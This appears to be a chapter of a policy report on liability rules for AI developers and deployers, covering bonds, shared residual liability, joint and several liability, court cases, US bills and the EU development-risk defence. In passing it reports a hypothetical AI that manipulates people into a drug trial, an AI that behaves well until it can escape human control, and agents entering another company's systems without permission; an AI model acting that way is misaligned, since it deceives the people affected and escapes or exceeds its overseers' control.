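A bond is a guarantee, usually from an insurer, that money will be available if a firm doesn't meet its obligations. The best evidence on the effects of requiring bonds comes from Texas, where oil and gas firms could leave unplugged wells behind when they went out of business. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a 2001 law that made every operator obtain a bond or similar guarantee.

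The requirement took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, and firms couldn't change them. Boomhower could therefore compare bonded and unbonded firms in the same month. He could also compare small firms with large ones, which already had enough assets to pay for damage and so should have changed little.

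In his online appendix, Boomhower estimates that the bond requirement raised the share of firms leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10%. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share stayed at 7%. Output at the smallest four fifths of firms fell by about 5% when they became bonded, and he found no measurable drop at licence renewals in the surrounding years.

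| Outcome in Texas | Estimated change after the law |
|---|---|
| Abandoned wells per lease, among firms leaving the industry | −65% |
| Violations of water protection rules per lease | −25% |
| Well blowouts per active drilling rig | −69% |

The evidence on exit and output is stronger than the evidence on blowouts, which comes from comparing the whole state before and after the law passed. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51%. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) shows that violations fell among small drillers but not large ones, which fits the theory well.

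The small firms with the worst records tended to leave the market, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, so small firms didn't simply become more careful. A bond requirement for AI deployers could likewise reduce harm mainly by changing which firms deploy AI. That would improve safety, but we would learn little from it about how much more each surviving firm had spent on care.

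Bonds also need to be large enough. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that the bonds required in 11 of 13 American states were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. Texas now has a record backlog of more than 11,000 such wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). Plugging a well is a routine job that typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. Regulators set bonds too low even for this work, and they would probably find it much harder to choose the right bond for an AI agent.

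### Hazardous work can move to smaller firms

So far we have treated the deployer's assets as fixed. But a company can choose to keep few assets where it expects large claims, for example by handing dangerous work to a small contractor.

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability expanded for hazards such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later. A small firm can close long before anyone sues over such harm. Using regressions, they linked the expansion to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors, and concluded that companies spinning off hazardous work may be a significant problem.

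The number of small firms is only indirect evidence, since firms enter an industry for many reasons. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares American states with different liability rules for toxic pollution, and its results are more reassuring. It finds that strict liability made accidental releases less frequent and less severe, after accounting for the possibility that pollution itself influences which states adopt it. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

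More recently, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that oil and gas wells change hands often, and that wells with low revenue are especially likely to go to firms with low revenue. In later years, the transferred wells produce about as much as similar wells, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. Avoiding clean-up costs seems to explain at least some of the sales better than buyers' greater skill at running old wells, which would be expected to raise output.

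A large company could do the same with AI by having a thinly funded contractor run its riskiest agents. If only deployers are liable, this lowers the damages the company can expect to pay without making the agents any safer. Residual liability makes the arrangement less attractive, because the developer would have to pay whatever damages the contractor couldn't, and so would want a higher price or more control.

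### When the developer can't pay either

Residual liability works only if the developer can pay for the harm, and it can't pay for very large harms. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. Removing that risk would be worth $1 billion to society but only $50 million to the developer, which can lose at most $50 billion.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer can't pay for all the harm it is responsible for, the other leading developers should pay the rest. For scale, he cites Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He bases the proposal on American guaranty associations, through which insurers cover claims against a member that has failed. A formula would set each developer's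 share according to how risky it is, and might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

Friedman expects developers to watch one another once they might have to pay for one another's disasters. They could agree on safety practices and outside audits, or form a mutual insurer that offers better terms to safer members, as many large American law firms have done. They would also have more reason to share alignment tools. At present, a developer that gives away such a tool bears the cost and gets little of the benefit, but under this rule, making rivals safer would reduce what it expects to pay for their disasters.

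One objection to making rivals pay is that a developer might take more risks. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible firm has exhausted its own assets. This prevents the rule from making that firm more careless, but it doesn't make the firm more careful, because a bankrupt developer loses everything it owns whether or not others pay the rest. Any improvement in safety therefore has to come from its rivals, or from its wish to reduce the share it would pay for disasters they cause.

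That share may not reward care very well, because computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure how big a developer is. Two developers of the same size would owe the same amount even if one spent ten times as much on alignment.

Each developer may also leave monitoring to the others. If four developers share a shortfall equally, a $3 million inspection that lowers the expected shortfall by $8 million saves each of them only $2 million, so none would pay for it alone. A developer can demand changes from a deployer through their contract, but it has no such contract with its rivals. Shavell notes that extending liability to other parties reduces risk only as far as they can control the firm that causes the harm. A mutual insurer could solve both problems by charging for inspections and refusing to cover unsafe members, so the proposal depends heavily on whether developers would form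 one.

Close cooperation between the largest AI companies risks weakening competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would be legal under American competition law, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. An agreement to delay new models until they pass certain tests could both prevent accidents and protect the companies that signed it from competition, and a regulator might find it hard to tell which purpose mattered more.

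Compulsory insurance avoids the risk of collusion, but it covers much less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) uses about $20 billion as an amount of damages that insurers could feasibly cover in full or in large part, which is less than a sixth of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Bonds have the same limit, because somebody must be able to guarantee the money.

### Punitive damages for near misses

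In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil suggests making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been far worse, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The company would pay for their injuries and for having deployed a system that might have done much more harm by deceiving people.

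Punitive damages can cover a very large catastrophe only if near misses are common. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the damages for each need to cover a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost. With at most $20 billion available per case, punitive damages could then cover a catastrophe costing $20 trillion, more than Friedman's figure for the pandemic. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, they could cover $200 billion. Weil gives the same two ratios and accepts that punitive damages would probably fail at the lower one.

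Near misses may be rarest for the most dangerous systems. Weil himself points out that a more capable AI system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, and so give no warning. Courts would also have to estimate the harm from a disaster that never happened, and he wants technical researchers to develop ways to do that.

A formal model by Chen supports part of the idea. Making AI companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can discourage them from giving AI systems too much autonomy, and society can gain even if research suffers. But when companies can direct research specifically at extreme risks, no liability rule in the model leads them to do the right amount of it, and direct limits on those risks can work better. Ramakrishnan (2026) goes further in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that liability has some perverse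 effects on leading developers and that regulators or independent experts with powers to investigate would need to counter them. Weil still considers liability the best tool for most of these problems, but if near misses turn out to be unlikely, he would consider requiring official approval for AI systems, as the United States does for new drugs.

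## Joint liability and the division of damages

When a developer and a deployer are both liable for the same harm, one rule determines how much the victim can collect from each firm, and another determines how the firms divide the cost between themselves. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full damages from either firm. The main alternative is several-only liability, also called proportionate liability, under which each firm owes the victim only its own share.

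Suppose a court divides a loss of 100 equally between a rich developer and a deployer worth 15. Under joint and several liability, the victim receives the full 100, and the developer ends up paying at least 85. Under several-only liability, the developer pays 50, the deployer pays 15, and the victim bears the other 35. As *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability* points out, the victim must also find and successfully sue every responsible party under several-only liability. That could be hard with AI, because a person harmed by an app may not know which company trained the model behind it.

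Courts usually divide damages between defendants either equally or by fault (Kornhauser and Revesz, *Joint Tortfeasors*, 1998). An equal division is simpler, but it can leave one firm with too little reason to take care.

### Why a fixed split fails

In the worked example, harm costs 100, the developer's measure costs 4 and the deployer's costs 2. Each measure prevents 5 of expected harm if the other firm is already careful. Both firms will therefore take care only if the developer pays at least 80% of the damages and the deployer at least 40%. Those shares add up to 120%, so no fixed split makes both firms take care unless they can bargain over it.

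| Developer's share of damages | Who takes care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Deployer only | 12 |
| Between 60% and 80% | Either firm, but not both | 12 or 14 |
| Above 80% | Developer only | 14 |

With an equal split, the deployer's measure saves it 5 if the developer is careless and 2.5 if the developer is careful. Both savings exceed the measure's cost of 2, so the deployer takes care either way. The developer's measure would then save the developer only 2.5, less than its cost of 4, so the developer does nothing and the total is 12. In the middle range, each firm would take care only if the other didn't, so the result depends on which firm can commit first to doing nothing.

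The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). If a team divides everything it produces among its members and nobody can observe individual effort, no division makes everyone work as hard as would be best for the team. A member who works harder does all the extra work but receives only part of what it produces.

Firms that share damages have the same problem. If the developer pays a share s, the two firms choose care so that

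−s(∂p/∂x)H = 1 and −(1 − s)(∂p/∂y)H = 1

These conditions match those for the best levels of care only if s and 1 − s both equal 1, which is impossible. With an equal split, each firm stops spending when its last euro still prevents two euros of harm.

A fixed split can lead both firms to take care when care comes in large steps and the two measures are complements. In the earlier example of marked answers and human review, the developer's marks prevent 10 of expected harm if somebody reviews the answers, so a 40% share of liability is enough to make the developer provide the marks. Any developer share between 40% and 60% makes both firms take care.

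Another solution is to drop the requirement that the payments add up to the harm. If each firm had to pay the full 100, each would save 5 by taking its safety measure, so both would take care. *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2009) cites several proposals of this kind that build on Holmström's work.

However, charging each firm for the whole harm would lead them to drop some worthwhile projects. Together, two careful firms would expect to pay 10 in damages for 5 of expected harm, so a deployment that costs society 11 would cost them 16. They could avoid the double charge by merging, since a single company would pay only once.

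### Making the careless firm pay everything

A court can get both firms to take care, without collecting more in damages than the harm, by making liability depend on how careful the developer was. For example, the developer could pay for all the harm if it took less care than the law required, and the deployer could pay for all of it otherwise.

| Who takes care | Developer's expected cost | Deployer's expected cost |
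|---|---|---|
| Both firms | 4 | 7 |
| Deployer only | 10 | 2 |
| Developer only | 4 | 10 |
| Neither firm | 20 | 0 |

The developer does better by taking care whatever the deployer does. The deployer can therefore expect to pay for any harm, so it also takes care, which reduces its cost from 10 to 7. The total cost is 11. A negligence rule for both firms also gives a total of 11, but this rule makes the deployer pay for the remaining harm, so the victim receives full compensation and the product's price reflects its full cost.

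The court needs to know what care the developer should have taken and whether the developer took it, but it needs no information about the deployer's care. In the example, both firms still take care if the court misjudges the developer no more than 40% of the time, provided it errs equally often in both directions. If firms could choose any level of care, even occasional mistakes could lead the developer to take somewhat too much or too little care.

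A bigger problem is that nobody has agreed on what care an AI developer should take. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that American government guidance lists broad principles such as safety and fairness but states that there is no consensus on how to measure them reliably. He suggests that courts could judge developers by the established practices of their field, as they do with doctors and lawyers. Negligence would then be easier to prove, but if most developers skipped a worthwhile measure, a developer that skipped it too would owe nothing, and the total in the example would rise to 12.

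The rule also works if the deployer pays all the damages when it was careless and the developer pays them otherwise. The deployer would then spend 2 to avoid an expected 10 in damages, and the developer would spend 4 to reduce its expected damages from 10 to 5. The total is again 11, and the court has to judge only whether the deployer was careful.

For many AI agents, the reverse version seems more practical. A court can fairly easily find out whether an operator kept backups or required a person to approve destructive commands, but it would struggle to judge years of alignment research. The reverse version also works with poorer deployers. If the developer is careful, a deployer needs assets of only 20 to have good reason to meet its own standard, compared with 40 if it has to pay for whatever harm remains.

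De Chiara and colleagues' conditional rule is a version of this idea, and it too may lead an operator to do only what the court can verify.

### When negligence makes the split irrelevant

Landes and Posner concluded that if the law requires the right level of care from each firm, and courts can see whether each firm met it, then any division of damages between two negligent firms works equally well. It doesn't matter whether a firm that pays the victim can recover anything from the other.

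Two careless firms would together owe 20 in expected damages, while taking care would cost the developer 4 and the deployer 2. However a court divided the 20, at least one firm would do better by taking care. The other would then have to pay for all the harm if it stayed careless, so it would take care too, and the courts would never have to divide damages.

In practice, courts often divide damages. Carvell and colleagues report that about two thirds of the product liability suits that ended in 1992 in the state courts of America's 75 largest counties named more than one defendant. They conclude that a perfect and predictable negligence standard is too strong an assumption. Golding shows that when firms know more than the court about how much care they took, letting one recover damages from the other can produce better results than making the firm that the victim sued pay all the damages.

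Joint and several liability also matters when only one firm is negligent. Kornhauser and Revesz compare it with several-only liability in a model of two firms that dump hazardous waste at the same site. Under several-only liability, a negligent firm pays only for its waste's share of the damage. If the other firm was careful, the victim can't collect the rest, so the negligent firm pays for only part of the harm it added.

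Dividing damages by causal contribution could discourage AI developers from spending on safety. Suppose a court attributes 30% of a harm to the model and 70% to the product built on it, and only the developer was careless. If expected damages total 10, the developer would expect to pay 3, which is less than the 4 it would cost to take care. Under joint and several liability, it would expect to pay the full 10. A court could also avoid this problem by dividing damages according to fault, because a careful deployer would then owe nothing and the developer would owe the full amount.

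### Strict liability and insolvent partners

Under strict liability, the victim can collect the full sum from solvent firms whether liability is joint or several-only, so the choice between the two rules does not affect care. Kornhauser and Revesz find that both rules produce too little care when each firm pays in proportion to its waste. For example, suppose damage equals the square of the total waste. Two firms that each dump one ton cause damage of 4 and pay 2 each. If one of them dumps a second ton, damage rises to 9 and that firm pays 6. It has added 5 to the damage but only 4 to its own costs, and the other firm pays the remaining 1.

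In *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989), Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that several of the division rules used by common-law courts are inefficient. In a second paper, published in 1990, they studied firms that might be unable to pay. Joint and several liability may not work better in this case, even though it makes the solvent firm pay for the insolvent one, because a large enough bill can exhaust the solvent firm's assets too. The solvent firm then has no reason to limit the damage, which they call a domino effect.

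Suppose the deployer has no money, there is a 20% chance of an accident, and the developer can spend 4 to limit the loss from 100 to 50. If the developer has assets of 50, joint and several liability gives it no reason to spend the money, because it would lose all its assets whether the loss was 100 or 50. Under several-only liability with equal shares, limiting the loss would reduce what the developer owes from 50 to 25. That is an expected saving of 5, which is more than the 4 it would spend, so it takes care.

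A developer with assets of 100 would save 10 by taking the measure under joint and several liability and 5 under several-only liability, so it would take the measure under either rule. If the measure cost 8, the developer would take it only under joint and several liability, even though the measure would still be worth 10 to society.

Joint and several liability therefore seems better for ordinary harms involving the largest AI developers, which can easily pay a deployer's share. The domino effect matters more for small developers and for disasters large enough to bankrupt anyone.

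### How joint liability changes settlements

Most of the theory above assumes that the victim is certain to win. In practice, joint and several liability also gives the victim a better chance of collecting the full amount. Kornhauser (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, explains that the rule generally makes a claim more valuable, which affects how much care defendants take.

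For example, suppose a victim has a claim of 100 and an independent 50% chance of winning against each of two equally responsible firms. Under several-only liability, the victim expects to collect 25 from each. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full 100 by winning against either firm. The chance of that is 75%, so each firm expects to pay 37.50. The larger expected payment gives both firms more reason to prevent the harm.

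Joint liability can also make settlement harder. The victim won't accept less than 75 in total. If the developer settles for 37.50 and that sum is deducted from the claim, the deployer has a 50% chance of paying the remaining 62.50 at trial. Its expected cost at trial is 31.25, so it won't pay the other 37.50 the victim requires.

The result changes if the victim will either win against both firms or lose against both. The victim then expects 50 from a trial. If the developer settles for 25, the deployer expects to pay 37.50 at trial, so it also has good reason to settle. Kornhauser and Revesz find that joint and several liability encourages settlement in such cases if legal costs are low, but may discourage it if they are high.

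AI cases could be of either type. If the main dispute is whether the chatbot caused the harm, the victim will probably either win against both firms or lose against both. If the case depends on how one firm trained the model and how the other supervised it, the outcomes will be more independent.

### What happened when states restricted joint liability

Many American states restricted joint and several liability in the 1980s and 1990s, typically so that a defendant could be required to pay the full damages only if its share of the blame reached a threshold, often 50%. These reforms provide some of the best evidence on how joint and several liability affects safety.

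In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2008) studied US births from 1989 to 2001. Several people can be responsible for an injury during childbirth, and the hospital is usually the defendant with the most money. Under joint and several liability, a hospital could have to pay for a doctor's mistake. Restricting the rule made doctors' liability depend more on their own care.

In their working paper, Currie and MacLeod used a 10% sample of births in the states whose laws had changed. They compared births in the same county before and after each change and allowed every state to have its own trend. Restricting joint liability reduced caesarean sections by about 7% and preventable complications by about 13%. It had no effect on complications that doctors can't prevent, such as a baby in the breech position, or on a standard score of newborn health. Caps on damages for pain and suffering,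 which only reduce what doctors may owe, raised caesarean sections by about 5% and preventable complications by about 6%.

The timing of the changes also supports a causal interpretation. New laws applied only to later births, and Currie and MacLeod found no effect in the year before the laws took effect. But when a court struck down a restriction, the old rule also applied to cases that had already begun. Preventable complications rose in the year before those rulings, which suggests that some doctors expected them and took less care.

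Carvell and colleagues studied accidental deaths using every American death certificate from 1981 to 2004. They excluded car accidents, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. Most of the remaining deaths came from causes such as falls, drownings, suffocation and fires.

| Group | Estimated change in accidental deaths after states restricted joint liability |
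|---|---|
| All ages | −2.8% to −3.4% |
| Ages 0 to 5 | About −6% |
| Ages 18 to 64 | No clear change |
| Ages 65 and over | −4% to −5% |
| All ages, more than five years after the change | −4.6% |

The overall estimates from Carvell and colleagues imply that restricting joint liability in every state would prevent roughly 1,400 to 1,700 deaths a year. They found no effect on car accidents or overdoses. Deaths outside hospitals fell by a similar amount, so better medical treatment probably doesn't explain the result. Carvell and colleagues suggest that wealthy defendants who no longer had to pay everyone's share of the damages brought other responsible parties into court, which gave people such as landlords more reason to prevent accidents.

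The evidence on deaths is weaker than the evidence on births. An earlier study by Rubin and Shepherd (2007) found no significant effect of these reforms on accidental deaths. Carvell and colleagues attribute their different result mainly to treating overdoses separately and allowing for different trends in each state. Both choices are reasonable, but it is a little worrying that the result depends on them. Another review, *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, reports that a study of hospital records from 1994 to 2007 also found fewer preventable complications after states restricted joint liability.

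None of these studies measured spending on safety directly. Deaths could fall because people stopped doing risky things rather than because they did them more carefully.

In the worked example, restricting joint liability can help for much the same reason as it did in maternity wards. If victims always collect from the developer and the developer can't recover anything from the deployer, the deployer takes no care and the total is 14. Under several-only liability with equal shares, the deployer takes care and the total falls to 12.

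But doctors have reputations to protect and insurance that can pay for most claims, while a new AI company may have neither. If the deployer is worth only 15, it takes no care under either rule. The developer still takes its measure with equal shares, so the total stays at 14, but if its share were 30%, it would not take the measure either, and the total would rise to 20. The American results are therefore a better guide to AI used by hospitals and banks than to AI sold by small start-ups.

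*The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* explains that economists generally favour joint liability where one party is well placed to monitor the others, such as a main contractor overseeing subcontractors, and proportionate liability where the parties act independently. By that standard, joint liability suits a developer that runs its own model and can suspend careless customers better than one that publishes its model for anyone to download.

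### Suing the supplier behind an AI product

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the most important American test of a supplier's liability so far. Megan Garcia sued the company that ran the Character.AI app, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to chatbots on the app, died by suicide.

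The founders had developed language models at Google, and Garcia alleged that the model behind the app was first built there. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing and specialised chips. In 2024 it agreed a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology and rehired the founders. Google argued that it was only an investor and service provider and had neither made nor distributed the app.

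In May 2025, the court allowed the product liability claim against Google to proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that the court treated Google as a possible component manufacturer because Garcia alleged that it "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app. At that stage the court had to assume her allegations were true, so it didn't decide whether Google had done this. Google denied making any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

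No court will now decide the question in this case, because Garcia reached a settlement with all the defendants in January 2026. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that they also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. The ruling is still an example of how a court might reason, but it doesn't bind other courts or show how a jury would have divided the damages.

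The case is also unusual because Character Technologies was both developer and deployer, with its own model and app, and its ties to Google were much closer than those between most developers and their customers. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of businesses could argue that it took no part in integrating the model into any particular product.

A test based on participation could discourage useful safety work. If a developer's engineers help a small integrator set up filters and test its chatbot, the product becomes safer, but their help could also be evidence that the developer participated in integrating the model. A developer worried about liability might instead provide only the model and a manual, and leave the rest to the integrator. Courts could reduce this problem by asking whether the developer's own contribution was careless, rather than how closely it worked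 with the integrator.

### Bills that name both firms

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would divide liability by giving AI developers and deployers separate duties. People could sue a developer for a defective design or a failure to warn, among other grounds. A deployer would be liable mainly if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

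This would give developers a strong reason to make their models safer, but it would do little to make ordinary deployers careful. An operator that gives an agent unnecessary access to a live database has probably neither modified the system nor intentionally misused it. If no other law made that operator pay, the result in the worked example would be 14, the same as under developer liability. State negligence law could give operators a reason to be careful if courts applied it to them.

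Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since proposed a bill that would make both operators and developers liable for hacking by AI agents, and that includes civil and criminal liability (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley promoted the idea at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, summarising it as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). His call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

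Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

The hearing followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without permission. OpenAI was running its own agents, so it would have borne both the developer's and the operator's shares under any rule. Hawley's principle is harder to apply when a customer runs the agent, because both firms may have contributed to the same harm. If both are liable, a court must still divide the damages, and in the worked example an equal split would lead only the deployer to take care.

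Criminal penalties could help because, unlike damages, they don't have to add up to the harm. Supporters at the hearing argued that civil and criminal liability would give both makers and users of AI more incentive to prevent attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In the worked example, if the firms split damages equally and the developer also paid a fine of slightly more than 30 whenever harm occurred, the developer's measure would save it just over 4 in expected payments. Both firms would then take care, and the total would fall to 11. A fine that applied only to deliberate or reckless conduct would rarely have this effect, because most developers that spend too little on safety neither intend harm nor knowingly ignore an obvious danger.

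## Harms that could not have been foreseen at release

A developer may release a model with a dangerous flaw that nobody yet knows how to find. Under pure strict liability, the developer would still have to pay for the resulting harm. European law has been more lenient since 1985, because the development-risk defence lets a manufacturer avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

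Thalidomide is the classic example of a product with unforeseen harms. Pregnant women took the drug for morning sickness before doctors learned that it could harm the fetus. According to Fondazione Rosselli's *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause*, a study for the European Commission, the first draft of the European rules in 1975 made manufacturers liable for unknown risks. Producers argued that this would discourage research. Consumer groups thought it unfair to leave individual victims with the losses from risks that science had not yet discovered. The final directive gave manufacturers a defence against liability for such risks but let each country remove it.

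### What the firm must prove

The leading judgment is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). British law allowed the defence if a producer of similar products could not have "been expected" to discover the defect. The Commission complained that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a firm could escape liability by following its industry's standard precautions.

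The Court held that the test is objective, so it doesn't matter what the firm itself knew or what precautions its industry usually takes. The firm must prove that even the most advanced knowledge at the time would not have revealed the defect. The Commission still lost, because it hadn't shown that British courts would apply their law any differently.

An AI developer therefore can't claim the defence just because it never read the relevant research or because its rivals skipped the same test. This standard is stricter than Choi's suggestion to judge negligence by the field's established practices.

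The European Court of Justice did limit the relevant knowledge to what was accessible when the product went on sale. It didn't define "accessible" and left hard cases to national courts. Fondazione Rosselli describes an example from the Advocate General, who advises the Court, in which a European manufacturer couldn't reasonably be expected to know about research that was published only in Chinese and never circulated outside the region. The example looks dated for AI, since Chinese developers are among the leaders and software can translate a paper in seconds. Today, inaccessible knowledge is more likely to be a finding that a company keeps to itself.

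### Knowledge that arrives after release

Article 11 of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), keeps the defence but extends the relevant period. The old rules counted only knowledge at the time of release. The new text also counts knowledge from the period when the product was "within the manufacturer's control", which includes any time when the manufacturer can supply software updates.

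Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027. In June, a university publishes a test that reveals a dangerous flaw, and in September the flaw injures somebody. Under the old rules, the developer could have used the defence, because nobody could have found the flaw in January. Under the new rules, it probably can't, because it could have run the test in June and corrected the model. If the injury happened in March instead, the defence might still succeed.

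The directive joins the two periods with "or", so a developer could argue that it only has to prove the flaw was undiscoverable in January. But that reading would leave the new words with almost no effect, and courts will probably reject it.

The longer period gives developers a reason to follow new research and retest released models. A developer that hosts its own model clearly keeps control. One that sells a model for download may keep control too, because it can supply a corrected version even if it can't make customers install it. Announcing the end of support might not end that control, since a developer keeps control as long as it is able to supply updates, even if it doesn't want to.

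### When ignorance is cheaper than research

Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) studied how liability affects a firm's decision to learn about the dangers it creates. In his model, a firm doesn't know whether its activity is safe or dangerous, but if it finds out, it can match its care to the danger. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), which builds on this model, summarises his main result as showing that strict liability leads firms to do the right amount of research and then take the right amount of care.

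The worked example can illustrate this with the deployer left out. Suppose the developer's model has a 25% chance of having a hidden flaw. A flawed model has a 20% chance of causing harm of 100, and a sound one causes none. As before, the developer can spend 4 on a measure that halves the chance of harm. It can also spend 1 on research that reveals whether the model has the flaw.

Without research, expected harm is 5. The measure costs 4 and would prevent only 2.5 of that harm, so it isn't worth taking. With research, the developer takes the measure only if it finds the flaw. The cost is then 14 (4 for the measure and 10 in expected harm), which averages 3.5 given the 25% chance of finding the flaw. The research itself costs 1, bringing the total to 4.5. This is less than 5, so the research is worth doing, but whether the developer does it depends on the liability rule.

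| Rule | Developer's expected cost without research | Developer's expected cost with research | Does it do the research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no defence | 5 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Defence for any flaw that nobody has found | 0 | 4.5 | No |
| Defence only for flaws that research could not have found | 5 | 4.5 | Yes |

If the defence covers any flaw that nobody has found, a developer that finds a flaw through research must then pay for it. The developer is better off not doing the research, and the third party bears the expected harm of 5.

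Under the European test, the defence preserves developers' incentive to run known tests but weakens their incentive to invent better ones. If somebody has already published a method that would reveal the flaw, the defence should fail even if nobody has tried the method on this model. But if finding the flaw would take a new method, the developer can keep the defence without trying to develop one. Fondazione Rosselli likewise warns that, in some crucial cases, the defence may give producers too little reason to advance knowledge about safety.

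Real tests also miss some flaws. If the research finds a flaw only 60% of the time, it reduces the total cost of care and harm from 5 to 4.1, so it is worth 0.9 to society. If courts excuse only the flaws that the research would have missed, a developer that skips the research expects to pay 3, while one that does it expects to pay 2.1 for care and damages. Doing the research therefore saves the developer the same 0.9. A court could allow the defence without discouraging this research, but only if it knew what the research would have found.

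### Negligence and insurance

A negligence rule can lead to too little research or too much. If a court judges the developer only by what it knew, a developer that does no research can skip the safety measure and pay nothing. Doing the research would cost it 2 on average, because the research costs 1 and there is a 25% chance that the developer would then have to spend 4 on the measure.

If the court instead requires the measure whenever the model was in fact flawed, a developer that does no research will take the measure every time, at a cost of 4. Research would cut its average spending on the measure to 1, saving it 3, but the research is worth only 1.5 to society. Bajtelsmit and Thistle credit Kaplow and Shavell with the general point that firms may gain more from information than society does, because firms that meet the required standard of care avoid liability.

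Insurance can discourage research even under strict liability. In the example, a developer that does no research could insure itself for a premium of 5. If it learned the truth before buying insurance, it would have a 75% chance of paying nothing and a 25% chance of paying a total of 14 for the measure and a higher premium. The average is 3.5, but a cautious firm may prefer a certain cost of 5. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this classification risk and show that it can make even free information unattractive. It is probably a bigger problem for small integrators than for large developers, which can absorb such a cost more easily.

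### National exceptions

Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence completely, while France, Germany and Spain did so for specific sectors, according to BusinessEurope (2004), an employers' lobby group. Article 18 of the European Union's new directive lets countries keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. The list of exceptions for software is therefore not yet settled. The article also doesn't specify whether an old exclusion automatically extends to software.

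Introducing a new exclusion is harder. The country must limit it to specific categories of products, justify it in the public interest and show that it goes no further than necessary. The country must then notify the Commission and wait six months, unless the Commission gives its opinion sooner. For example, a country that wanted to remove the defence for AI medical software from 9 December 2026 would normally have had to notify the Commission by early June.

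If only a few countries exclude the defence, developers may still have little incentive to do research, because they usually sell the same model in many countries. Suppose that finding the flaw requires a new method, and that 10% of the expected harm occurs in countries without the defence. A developer that does no research expects to pay 0.5. If it does the research and finds the flaw, it loses the defence everywhere, so its expected cost is still 4.5. In this example, research saves the developer money only if more than 90% of the harm occurs in countries without the defence. Even so, victims in a country that excludes the defence would receive compensation.

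### What the defence is worth to producers

Fondazione Rosselli tried to measure the economic effects of the defence in a 2004 study, which the Commission took into account in a 2006 review of the old directive, according to Mondaq's *European Commission's Third Report on the Product Liability Directive*.

The study concludes that removing the defence would be extremely costly for companies and, in the long run, for consumers. It predicts higher insurance costs in some industries, no insurance for some of the riskiest technologies, and less radical innovation.

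The evidence for these predictions is thin. The researchers contacted 291 companies, associations, experts and government bodies, and 89 responded, including only 24 of the 162 companies and producers' associations. Producers had an interest in keeping the defence, and most were predicting how they would behave under a law they had never faced. The researchers also held telephone interviews and two workshops, which added detail but did not make the sample representative.

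Differences between countries provided little support for the defence. Insurance rates didn't vary with the national rules. This isn't strong evidence against the defence, because Finland and Luxembourg were too small for a reliable comparison and most large companies sold their products under several countries' rules at once.

Firms had also rarely used the defence in court, though Fondazione Rosselli suggests that private settlements may hide part of its effect. Fondazione Rosselli accepts that comparing the extra costs to companies with the benefits to consumers is almost impossible. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that producers value the defence, but not that society gains from it.

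### Which AI failures are undiscoverable?

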